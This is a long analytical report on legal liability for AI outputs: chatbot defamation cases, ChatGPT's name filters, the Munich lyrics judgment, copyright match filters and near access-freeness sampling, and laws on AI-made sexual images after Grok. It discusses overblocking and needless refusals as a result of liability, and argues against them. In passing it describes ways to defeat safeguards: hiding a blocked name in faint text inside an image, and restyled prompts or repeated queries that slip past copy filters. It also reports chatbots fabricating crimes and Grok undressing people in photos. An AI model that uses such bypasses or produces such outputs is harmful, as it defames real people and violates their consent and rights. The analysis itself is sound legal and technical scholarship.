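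The theorem also does little to excuse Google's error in Munich. The software didn't have to rely on a rare fact from training, because it had just retrieved the relevant pages, and none of them made the connection. Google could have added a second check that each accusation appeared in a source about the same company. That check would have missed some errors and rejected some good summaries, but it would have caught the mistake in this case.

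### Blocked names and a withdrawn model

OpenAI appears to have used name filters. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer and showed an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the television journalist David Faber.

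ChatGPT falsely described Hood, the mayor of a small Australian district, as having been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose as a whistleblower. It also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Hood threatened to sue in 2023. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that OpenAI resolved the dispute by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and suggested that this might have been the start of the name filters.

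OpenAI told journalists that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name David Mayer and that the company was working on a fix. Within days ChatGPT could write that name again, but it still stopped at the other names. OpenAI didn't publish a list of blocked names or explain why each was blocked. The link with the law is therefore strongest for Hood, who had threatened legal action, and much weaker for Zittrain and Faber.

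A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name. Users first suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, had asked for the block. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian, had problems for years because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. ChatGPT couldn't write a letter to any David Mayer or discuss a student of that name. Ars Technica described how strangers could also exploit the filter by hiding a blocked name in faint letters in an image, so that ChatGPT broke off its answer when a user asked about the image.

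The error message was clumsy but less misleading than the deflections common in Chinese chatbots, since users could see that something had gone wrong. They couldn't see why, however, and many suspected a conspiracy. People who wanted to know whether the accusation against Hood was true learned nothing. A fixed reply stating that ChatGPT had produced false claims about him and that he had been the whistleblower would have protected his reputation better than silence. It would also have been as safe as the error message, because OpenAI's lawyers could have approved the wording in advance.

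On 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma, Google's family of small models for developers, had invented a rape allegation against her, with links that didn't support it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that people who weren't developers had been using Gemma for factual questions, which it had never intended.

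The withdrawal was limited. Developers could still use Gemma through a programming interface and download its weights, so the model could keep producing the same falsehood elsewhere. Users probably lost little, since better chatbots were available for factual questions. No court had ordered Google to act, and Blackburn's letter was political pressure, not a legal claim. But another person from Tennessee had sued Google over similar statements eight days earlier, and Blackburn mentioned his complaints. It is therefore hard to tell how much Google was responding to legal risk and how much to political pressure.

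### The American fault standard

American law gives providers much more room for error. Since *Sullivan*, public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the U.S. Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court held that private individuals need to prove less, but that states may not impose defamation liability without fault. American courts also rarely order someone to stop speaking before trial, so most claimants seek damages.

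*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, applied these rules to ChatGPT. In 2023, a journalist had asked the chatbot to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights group. ChatGPT first said that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

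The Georgia court gave OpenAI judgment without a trial, for several independent reasons. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given the warnings and ChatGPT's obvious trouble with the link. It also found no evidence of negligence, let alone actual malice, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users that some remained. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault simply for releasing a system it knew would make mistakes. The judge rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability. Walters had also suffered no loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

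The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI, since the only reader quickly stopped believing the accusation. A court might well decide differently if an employer had rejected a job applicant because of such an answer. The Hangzhou court reached a similar result in a case about an invented university campus, where the provider had also displayed warnings and the user could not prove any loss.

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* is a harder case for the provider. In his complaint (Starbuck, 2025), the filmmaker and political activist Robby Starbuck accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. In December 2023 he publicly told Google that its chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him and, according to Starbuck, wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawsuit concerns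 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented sexual assaults, a criminal record and a shooting. All came after Google's legal department received two letters that summer.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that he suffered damage, or that Google acted with actual malice. The judge rejected all three arguments, so the case can continue, but Starbuck hasn't proved any of these allegations. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware only has to show that success is conceivable, and Google had agreed to assume for the purposes of its request that an AI answer can be defamatory.

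Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users is particularly doubtful because the figure comes from the AI's own output. Google replied that his complaint itself portrays the AI as a habitual source of falsehoods, so the figure is no more reliable than the AI's other statements about him. But he also describes two people who approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, which is better evidence that the statements reached others.

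The author James Keene has also sued over AI Overviews. Keene was an FBI informant, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and later attributed the murders of three women to him. In June 2026, an overview allegedly described him as being in a North Carolina prison. Google's system had probably confused him with the prisoner he informed on. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's expanded complaint, filed in October, claims that the false statements continued until late September.

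If these allegations are true, both men told Google about the problem and the model continued to produce similar accusations. The details kept changing, which also shows the limits of the German approach. An order against describing Starbuck as a sex offender would not stop the model from falsely linking him to a shooting, and he would have to return to court for each new false claim.

Companies still have some reason to be cautious under the fault standard. *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on Volokh's law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how liability for negligence could lead to overblocking. A company would have to defend many claims at great expense, and juries might find even the best design unreasonable because it had allowed one false accusation. Volokh expects companies to respond by limiting what their models write about real people,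 including accurate information. A small company that couldn't afford libel insurance might not enter the market.

Volokh also points out that a reporter knows whether a story is about a senator or a private citizen and can check the facts accordingly. A model probably can't reliably tell the two apart. A provider trying to avoid negligence towards private citizens may therefore make its answers about politicians more cautious too, which would give politicians protection that the Supreme Court deliberately denied them in *Sullivan*. But Volokh doesn't conclude that providers should be immune, because carmakers also face expensive lawsuits and imperfect juries, and the threat of liability pushes them to build safer cars.

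### What the victim is owed

A chatbot's warning that its answers may be wrong is addressed to users, who can check the answers or accept the risk. The person whom a false answer describes has made no such choice, gets nothing from the conversation and may never learn that it took place. A local mayor can lose votes and a publisher can lose customers because of an answer that neither ever saw. If courts accept a warning as enough to protect the provider from liability, they allow the provider and the user to agree to put the risk on someone else.

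A warning can still reduce harm, because a reader who disbelieves an accusation does less damage with it. This is the best justification for *Walters*. It is weaker for AI Overviews, which appear above search results whether or not the user asked for them. Techdirt cites Pew Research Center findings that people are less likely to click on links when a summary appears. An invented accusation may also have no source for a reader to check.

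A chatbot's false answer is also harder to correct than a newspaper's error. A newspaper can print a correction where the same readers will probably see it, but a chatbot answers each user privately, so improving its later answers does nothing for people who already received the false one. Providers could use their records to inform those users, with some loss of privacy, but none of the cases described here required them to.

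The victim also has nobody else to sue. If a search engine links to a defamatory article, the injured person can sue the article's author. In the Munich case, the false connection appeared on none of the linked websites, so the publishers could only sue Google. This was one reason the judges held Google responsible.

### Notice and correction

A middle rule would make a provider liable only if it failed to act after someone told it about a false statement. This would address the provider's main difficulty, which is that it cannot know in advance which of millions of people its model will defame. The victim can point to the exact sentence and often prove that it is false. The provider's costs would also depend on the number of complaints rather than the number of answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a year, receives 1,000 complaints and spends 100 euros on each would pay a tenth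 of a cent per answer.

The Munich ruling is closer to this rule than headlines about direct liability suggest. LG München I left open whether Google should have to check a statement only after receiving notice, because the publishers had complained twice. The judges firmly rejected only a narrower version of the rule, in which Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious. It is rarely obvious to an outsider that two companies are unconnected, so that version would leave most victims without help. In the United States, notice makes actual malice easier to prove, because a company that has received evidence of an error can no longer claim ignorance. Volokh counts claims over fabricated quotations that keep appearing after notice among the strongest.

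Wu's objection to liability after complaints is also serious here, because a dishonest businessman has as much reason to complain as an innocent one. If providers blocked a name after every complaint, people could remove true accounts of their own misconduct from the most widely used sources of information. So a notice should identify the statement and include some evidence that it is false, and the provider should be free to reject the notice.

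The rule would also need to encourage providers to correct false answers rather than refuse to answer. Google's later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which was more useful than a refusal and better for the publisher's reputation. Yet in the Munich case the correction did not remove the risk of repetition or prevent the injunction. A better rule would count a documented correction and a working check on later answers as reasonable care, even if a paraphrase of the false claim occasionally got through. The provider would still be liable if it ignored the complaint or if the same accusation kept returning, as Starbuck and Keene allege.

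Courts could borrow an idea from the Chinese approval tests to discourage name blocking. When a provider reports that it has corrected an error, the court could ask it to show that the model still answers ordinary questions about the person, such as what office a mayor holds. This would be easy to check and would reveal a filter like the one for Brian Hood. American courts might find the requirement hard to impose because the Constitution limits their power to compel speech, but they could still consider the model's answers when deciding whether the provider acted reasonably.

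A pure notice rule doesn't protect people who don't know what a chatbot tells others about them, because they can't complain in time and nobody compensates them for the harm done before they find out. A general duty of care would cover part of this gap. For answers based on retrieved pages, it could require the provider to check that serious accusations appear in a source about the right person. For answers from memory, it could require the provider to have the model answer "I don't know" when asked whether a little-known person has a criminal record. Such a model would decline some questions it could have answered correctly, but it could still discuss the rest of the person's life.

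## Copied lyrics and characters: match filters and constrained sampling

Copying is hard to block precisely, because courts protect passages that are shorter and more heavily altered than a simple comparison can recognise. It should otherwise be one of the easier violations to block, since a filter can compare each answer with the original, whereas a filter for false accusations has no list of true statements to check against.

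### The Munich lyrics judgment

In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled against two OpenAI companies and for GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

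GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were or how its chorus went, and then asked for the verses. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of GPT-4o whose instructions described them as experts on song lyrics. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words could only have come from the models. Some answers reproduced most of a song, while others gave the correct chorus but invented the verses.

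OpenAI replied that users can provoke a model into writing almost anything, and demonstrated this with a puzzle of thirteen small tasks whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle supported GEMA, whose lawyers had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts. They ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They found that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the text could be recovered from the weights.

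The court then held that the memorised lyrics were illegal copies, even though a model stores only numbers spread across its weights. It compared this to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but still counts as a copy of the song. German and EU law allow companies to copy works in order to analyse them for patterns. In the court's view, that exception covers preparing training data but not whole lyrics that remain in the finished model.

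The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the company had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the short prompts supplied none of the lyrics. Responsibility might have shifted to a user who had provoked the copying. OpenAI argued that the random element in its answers meant it wasn't offering the public any fixed text, but the judges considered it enough that users could call up the lyrics.

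The court also held OpenAI liable for damages because the company had been at least negligent. Researchers had documented memorisation in GPT-2 by 2021, and one of them worked for OpenAI at the time. The court accepted that nobody has found a complete way to prevent such output, but it didn't treat this as an excuse. It reasoned that if memorisation is unavoidable, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. OpenAI also asked for six months to comply. The judges refused because the company had known about the infringements for a year and had said it could train a new model in six months.

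OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music magazine laut.de mentioned it in *KI-Urteil* (2026). Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce each of the injunction's two parts if it deposits 200,000 euros as security. *KI-Urteil* mainly reports another victory for GEMA, in which the same court ruled against the music generator Suno. That judgment isn't final either. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it contradicts a British ruling in the case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI, so courts still disagree about whether a model contains copies of what it memorises.

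### Two Chinese rulings on Ultraman

Chinese courts had already dealt with copied output in two cases about Ultraman, a superhero from a Japanese science fiction franchise. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes the first, which the Guangzhou Internet Court decided in February 2024. A company's website generated images using another firm's model. When the rights holder asked for "Ultraman Dyna", the site produced a close likeness.

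The court ordered the company to use technical measures such as keyword filters to prevent images substantially similar to Ultraman. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model. The rights holder demanded 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. As in Germany, the company's lack of care mattered for compensation. The court listed the precautions it expected, including a complaints channel, warnings to users and labels on generated images, but said that courts shouldn't burden providers excessively.

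The second case concerned a platform where users could train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that make an image generator good at one subject. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train them, and the platform promoted the results on its homepage. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in September 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' copyright infringement but hadn't infringed directly. An appeal court upheld the decision that December.

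The Hangzhou court applied fault liability, asking whether the platform should have noticed the copying and could have prevented it. According to Hogan Lovells, one important factor was how reliably the add-ons reproduced the character. Ordinary image generation is random and hard to predict, so a provider has less reason to expect a particular copy, but an Ultraman add-on produces Ultraman nearly every time. Randomness can therefore help a provider under the Hangzhou approach, whereas the Munich judges gave it no weight.

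The platform had to delete the infringing images and add-ons. The rights holder wanted all Ultraman material removed, but the court refused because some uses, such as study, research and personal enjoyment, are lawful, as Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) explains.

| | Munich | Guangzhou | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider did | Trained and ran the models | Ran a website using another firm's model | Hosted add-ons trained by users |
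| What it must stop | Keeping the lyrics in its models and giving them in answers | Generating images substantially similar to Ultraman | Hosting the infringing images and add-ons |
| What the court refused to order | A ban on crediting the songwriters with altered lyrics | Removal of Ultraman from the training data | Deletion of all Ultraman material |
| Payment | Damages, with the amount still to be set | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |

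The Hangzhou order is the easiest to obey, because the platform can find the files and delete them. The Guangzhou order covers images that don't exist yet, and a keyword filter enforces it poorly. The filter would block a request for a lecture poster that merely had "Ultraman" in the title, and it would miss a request for a silver and red giant with glowing oval eyes.

A filter can keep the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but it can't remove them from the model weights, where the Munich order also forbids them. To comply fully, OpenAI would have to buy a licence, retrain the models so that they don't memorise the lyrics, or stop using the models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* predicts that providers will combine output rules and filters with licences or retraining. The Munich order carries fines of up to 250,000 euros per breach, so a provider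 has much more reason to overblock lyrics in Germany than to overblock pictures of Ultraman in China.

### How a match filter works

Providers add filters that compare answers with existing works because training a model to refuse requests for lyrics isn't enough. In Larsen's tests of small models, refusals varied most from run to run when the request was for copyrighted text.

Such a filter starts with a collection of protected texts. The software converts each text to lowercase and removes punctuation and line breaks, so that trivial changes don't prevent a match. It then cuts the text into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words. A lyric of 200 words produces 193 runs, beginning with words 1 to 8 and words 2 to 9. For each run, the software stores a hash, a short number calculated from the words, because it can look up a number much faster than search through text. The stored hashes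 form the index.

While the model writes, the software calculates the hash of the latest eight words and looks for it in the index. One match may be a coincidence or a common phrase, so the provider sets a length threshold. If the threshold is 20 words, the filter acts after 13 consecutive matches. It can then stop the answer, or go back a few words and block the original's next word so that the model continues differently.

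Checking the model's answer catches copying that the user never asked for. Music publishers who sued Anthropic in 2023 alleged that its chatbot Claude, when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, had responded with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". A filter that checked the prompt for song titles would have missed this.

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a filter of this kind for code. It compares about 150 characters, made up of a suggestion and the code around it, with public code on GitHub. If the user has blocked matches, Copilot withholds a matching suggestion. Otherwise it can show the suggestion with a link to the original code and its licence. GitHub estimates that fewer than 1% of suggestions match. In its terms for business customers, GitHub has promised to defend them against copyright claims only if they block matches, which is good evidence that legal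 risk, and not only quality control, drives the use of the filter.

Google's Gemini can stop an answer that too closely resembles existing material and return the reason code "RECITATION". Google advises developers to make the prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to depart from a memorised text, in which each word is usually the model's most likely next word. If a model assigns every token of a 100-token verse a 99% probability, it reproduces the whole verse 37% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature zero. A provider that lowers the temperature to avoid invented accusations may therefore increase copying.

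In January 2025, a federal judge in California approved a partial agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers. Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, apply comparable ones to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement sets no maximum error rate. A copied verse leads to an investigation instead of a fine, so Anthropic has little reason to refuse every question about songs.

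### What match filters miss and wrongly block

Two of the passages in the Munich case show how hard it is to choose a threshold. The court held that 25 words from "36 Grad" (about 131 characters) and 15 words from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" (about 107 characters) were each original enough for protection on their own. A lyrics filter with Copilot's threshold of 150 characters would let both through if they appeared alone. A threshold of 100 characters would catch them but would also block many more quotations and stock phrases.

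The filter also misses copies with small changes. If it requires eight identical words in a row, changing every eighth word defeats it. The altered text may still be illegal, because German courts ask whether the original elements of the work remain recognisable. Several of ChatGPT's answers in the Munich case mixed real lyrics with invented ones and still infringed copyright.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that prevented all exact copying from the training data, then got around it with slightly altered prompts that asked for the same text in a different style. Even the original prompts sometimes produced close copies, because the model avoided the exact wording and returned to the memorised text a few words later. Forcing a model to choose another word can therefore make copying harder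 to detect.

A filter that looked for similar meaning instead of identical words would catch more illegal paraphrases, but it would also block lawful ones, because a lawful summary and an illegal adaptation can both be close to the original in meaning. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, so anyone may explain what "Über den Wolken" is about.

False positives also come from the index. If a modern song quotes a traditional nursery rhyme, the index contains the rhyme too, and the filter may block it although it is in the public domain. The filter may also stop a songwriter from having her own lyrics proofread. It can't determine whether a passage is free to use unless somebody has recorded the passage's copyright status, which can differ from country to country. No index is complete, because copyright usually arises as soon as someone writes a text, without registration.

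Quotation is a harder case because a critic may lawfully quote two lines of a song to make a point about them. LG München I held that this exception didn't cover OpenAI's models, because quotation requires intellectual engagement with the work and the court considered models incapable of it. If other courts adopt this reasoning, a chatbot that helps a student write about a song may have to leave out the line under discussion, even though the student could lawfully quote it. A court could avoid this by considering why the user asked for the quotation. The Munich case didn't test that approach, since GEMA's lawyers had asked the models only for the lyrics.

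A filter's response to a match affects both how honest and how helpful the AI is. When an answer breaks off without explanation, users have to guess why, as they did when ChatGPT blocked certain names. Copilot can show the source of the match, which gives users more information than a refusal would, though naming the source doesn't make an unlicensed copy lawful.

### Near access-freeness

Match filters compare finished text with a list of protected works. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a sampling method that needs no list when the model writes and comes with a mathematical bound on copying. The idea comes from American copyright law, under which a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, neither has infringed the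 other's copyright.

The method therefore compares the real model with a hypothetical one that never had access to the work. Let C be a protected work, x a prompt and y a possible answer. Let p be the provider's model and safe a model trained without C. The provider's model is k-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and answer,

log₂ ( p(y | x) / safe(y | x) ) ≤ k

The number k is a distance measured in bits. At k = 0 the two models behave identically, and each extra bit allows the real model to be twice as likely to give a particular answer. Adding up all answers that are substantially similar to C gives

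chance of copying C ≤ 2^k × chance that the safe model copies C

If the safe model would reproduce a verse by accident once in a trillion answers and k is 10, the real model will do so at most about once in a billion. But if the user pastes the whole verse into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will copy it too, so the bound offers no protection. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor also reproduces whatever someone pastes into it. The Munich court similarly said that responsibility might shift to a user who provokes the copying.

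### Sampling from two models

To build such a model, the provider splits the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one of them. It trains one model on each half. For every work, at least one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The software then takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible answer, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and samples from them:

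p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models and Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities. Take a prompt with three possible answers, the third of which is a copied verse that only the first model has seen:

| Answer | First model | Second model | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful answer A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6249 |
| Lawful answer B | 0.3 | 0.3999 | 0.3 | 0.3750 |
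| Copied verse | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000125 |

The smaller values add up to 0.8001, so the chance of the copied verse is now 0.0001 / 0.8001, or about 1 in 8,000, down from 1 in 5. Both lawful answers remain available. The value of k is −log₂(0.8001), or about 0.32 bits, so a copy is at most 1.25 times as likely as it would be from the model that never saw the verse.

If 100,000 people a year sent this prompt, about 12 or 13 would still receive the verse. Real verses are better protected, because a model that has never seen a long text is extremely unlikely to write it by chance. A very short phrase is less protected, since the second model may well produce it on its own.

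The method can also work one token at a time, but then the bits for each token add up. If the two models overlap by 80% at each of 20 tokens, k reaches about 6.4, and a copy may be up to 86 times as likely as under the safe model. If the safe model gives each token of the original a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of copying all 20 is still below 1 in a quintillion.

A variant called CP-k keeps a model trained on all the data and uses the two half-data models as checkers. The software drafts an answer with the full model and accepts it only if neither checker gives it a much lower probability. The largest gap allowed is k bits. Suppose the full model gives the copied verse a 10% chance and the second checker gives it 0.01%. The full model's probability is 1,000 times higher, a gap of about 10 bits, so with k set to 3 the software rejects the verse and drafts again. This kind of resampling needs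 no examples of banned text.

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on a set of small photographs to which they had added many copies of two images. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, and each model trained on half the data reproduced the one in its half. The combined system reproduced neither. The experiment shows that the method can work when researchers know which images to separate, though doing the same for every song on the internet would be much harder.

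### Objections to the guarantee

Separating the data is the weakest point in practice. A hit song may appear on thousands of lyrics sites, in reviews and in social media posts. If copies end up in both halves of the data, both models may memorise the song, and the smaller of the two probabilities will then still be high. The Munich judgment names repetition in the training data as a suspected cause of memorisation, so the songs most likely to cause lawsuits are also the hardest to confine to one half. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) reports that several critics consider the necessary data cleaning infeasible for large models.

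Cohen regards the legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann as the sharpest criticism. They argue that a company that copies a song from one website can't defend itself by showing that it would otherwise have copied the song from another. If the "safe" model learned the lyrics from a second website, its behaviour doesn't show whether the copying was lawful.

Cohen also proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still copy word for word. Suppose the first model in the table above has instead memorised the verse so thoroughly that it gives the verse a probability of 1 and the other answers 0. The smaller values are then 0, 0 and 0.0001. After rescaling, the copied verse has a probability of 1, so the user always receives it. The bound technically still holds, because k has risen to about 13.3 bits, but it now guarantees only that the chance of copying is at most 100%.

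Cohen proves that this can happen even when the prompt contains only a work's unprotected ideas. He constructs a training method for which the two-model algorithm reproduces the work from those ideas, as long as they identify it uniquely. Another construction lets a user extract a few bits of the training data with each prompt, so 100 prompts at 10 bits each would recover a 1,000-bit passage. These training methods are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary situations, but a lawyer couldn't rely on the definition alone.

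Li, Shen and Kawaguchi designed an attack that repeatedly queries an image model, and in experiments it reliably obtained infringing pictures despite CP-k. Cohen considers this good evidence against the algorithm but notes that they tested a modified version of it.

A provider could avoid the case in which k rises to 13.3 bits by refusing whenever the two models' probabilities differ too much. This would cause over-refusal on obscure subjects, where the only relevant document may be in one half of the data. Sampling from the smaller probabilities isn't much better there. Suppose one document gives the year in which a village bridge opened. The model trained on it gives the correct year a 90% chance and spreads the rest evenly over 99 other years. The other model gives each of the 100 years a 1% chance. After the software combines them, the correct year has only a 9% chance, so users will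 usually get a wrong one. The method suppresses any information that only one model has learned, including facts like this one that copyright doesn't protect.

This supports the broader objection of Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, who argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy. Privacy methods try to limit what anyone can learn from a single document, but copyright allows people to learn facts and ideas from a work and, in some circumstances, to copy parts of it. Cohen agrees with them about copyright but thinks they criticise a claim that Vyas and colleagues never made. Vyas and colleagues say their method can't rule out infringement in all settings. Even so, the bridge example shows that a bound on copying can make a model less truthful.

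Cohen proposes a different guarantee, named after the "clean room" in which engineers develop a product without seeing a competitor's. Suppose a careful user would have at most a one in a million chance of copying a song if the training data had contained neither the song nor anything derived from it. The guarantee might then limit her chance with the real model to one in a thousand. It covers everything she does with the model, including repeated prompts, but doesn't protect someone who sets out to copy. Cohen proves that differential privacy, which limits how much any one training document can affect the model, provides this guarantee if the data contains at most one item derived from each protected work. This again requires very thorough cleaning of the data, which he suggests may be practical for smaller, carefully chosen collections.

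### Cost and legal value

Training two models on half the data each takes roughly as much computing as training one model of the same size on all of it. But each model learns from only half as much text, and the service has to run both for every answer. CP-k adds the full model, which about doubles the computing needed for training and can triple what is needed to produce a draft. Vyas and colleagues call the extra computing relatively modest and report little loss of quality in their experiments. Doubling the computing for every answer is a large expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and no major chatbot provider has announced that it uses the method.

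The Munich ruling gives providers another reason to hesitate. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could contain its entire training data and still satisfy their definition, as long as it never produced a close copy. Munich Regional Court I, however, treats storing memorised lyrics in the weights as an infringement in itself. The method might therefore help a provider obey the ban on outputting the lyrics and show that it took care, but it wouldn't satisfy the ban on keeping them in the model.

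Under copyright law, unlike defamation law, a provider can buy permission. The Munich judges mentioned that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking a licence. If a licence costs less per answer than the answer earns, the chatbot can give users the lyrics they asked for. Songs outside the licence would still need a filter, but the chatbot could summarise the song, link to a licensed lyrics site and explain that it can't reproduce the words.

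## Sexual images of children and of real people

Zero tolerance has its widest support for sexual images of children, which, unlike song lyrics, no licence can make lawful. Yet under most of the statutes, liability also depends on what the provider knew, intended or did to prevent the image. Several statutes now also cover sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people who never agreed to them.

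### What the law bans

U.S. federal law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute or possess child sexual abuse material, including altered images of an identifiable child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without real children, although obscene ones can still be illegal. Pfefferkorn concludes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the Constitution protects some AI-generated abuse material but not, for instance, faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

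Federal law requires platforms to promptly report apparent child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it, as Pfefferkorn explains elsewhere. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of adults, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request.

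The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program or service made for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A general image generator that occasionally produces a banned image probably falls outside this offence, because nobody made it for that use. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, so no court had ruled on this.

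Another offence in the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, covers making or supplying generators of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the company supplied the tool for that use, so the company's own intention isn't decisive. The company has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The defence fails if a court thinks that one more filter would have been reasonable, so a company has good reason to add a margin of safety. Managers who agreed to the offence face up to three years in prison.

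### The European Union's new ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted on 8 July 2026, adds two bans to the EU's AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The AI Act's fines for banned practices reach 35 million euros or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

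The bans take a company's safeguards into account. Under the EU rule, a company may not offer a system intended to make such material. Any other system is banned only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. Because the lack of safeguards is part of the offence, an authority would presumably have to show that they were missing. In the United Kingdom, the company has to prove that it had them in place. People who use an AI system break the EU rule only if they set out to make the banned material.

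The regulation doesn't say how often a system that samples its outputs must generate an image for that image to count as "reproducible". An image that appears once and never again hardly qualifies, but a persistent user could obtain one that appears once in a thousand attempts. The regulation is also inconsistent about how well safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while an explanatory recital also accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, so a cautious company will follow the article's stricter wording.

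| Rule | What liability depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child abuse material | Knowledge | In force |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | The tool's purpose, with a defence of ignorance for possession or supply | Not in force in August 2026 |
| UK offence on intimate image generators | The tool's apparent purpose, with a defence of all reasonable steps | Since 29 June 2026 |
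| EU bans in the AI Act | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without reasonable safeguards | Since 2 December 2026 |

None of these rules is zero-tolerance in the sense of punishing a careful provider for one output.

The bans also have critics who support their aim. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans through the wrong procedure and still let European companies export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, called for reasonable safeguards but warned against endangering open-source development. The final recital partly addresses this concern, because what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the company released the system, and the developer of a downloadable model can't repair copies that other people already have.

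### Grok

The EU added these bans largely because of Grok, the xAI chatbot that had already made the false claim about Campact's funding. On 29 December 2025, xAI launched a feature that let Grok edit images. Users of the social network X soon found they could ask it to undress people in ordinary photos. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of sexualised images of people who had not consented, mainly women and girls. Some showed minors.

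Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). India demanded an immediate audit and threatened to remove X's immunity for its users' posts. The EU opened formal proceedings against X, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began an investigation. In March, the European Commission acknowledged that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making such images, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The Council and Parliament added a ban to the Omnibus that was not in the Commission's original proposal.

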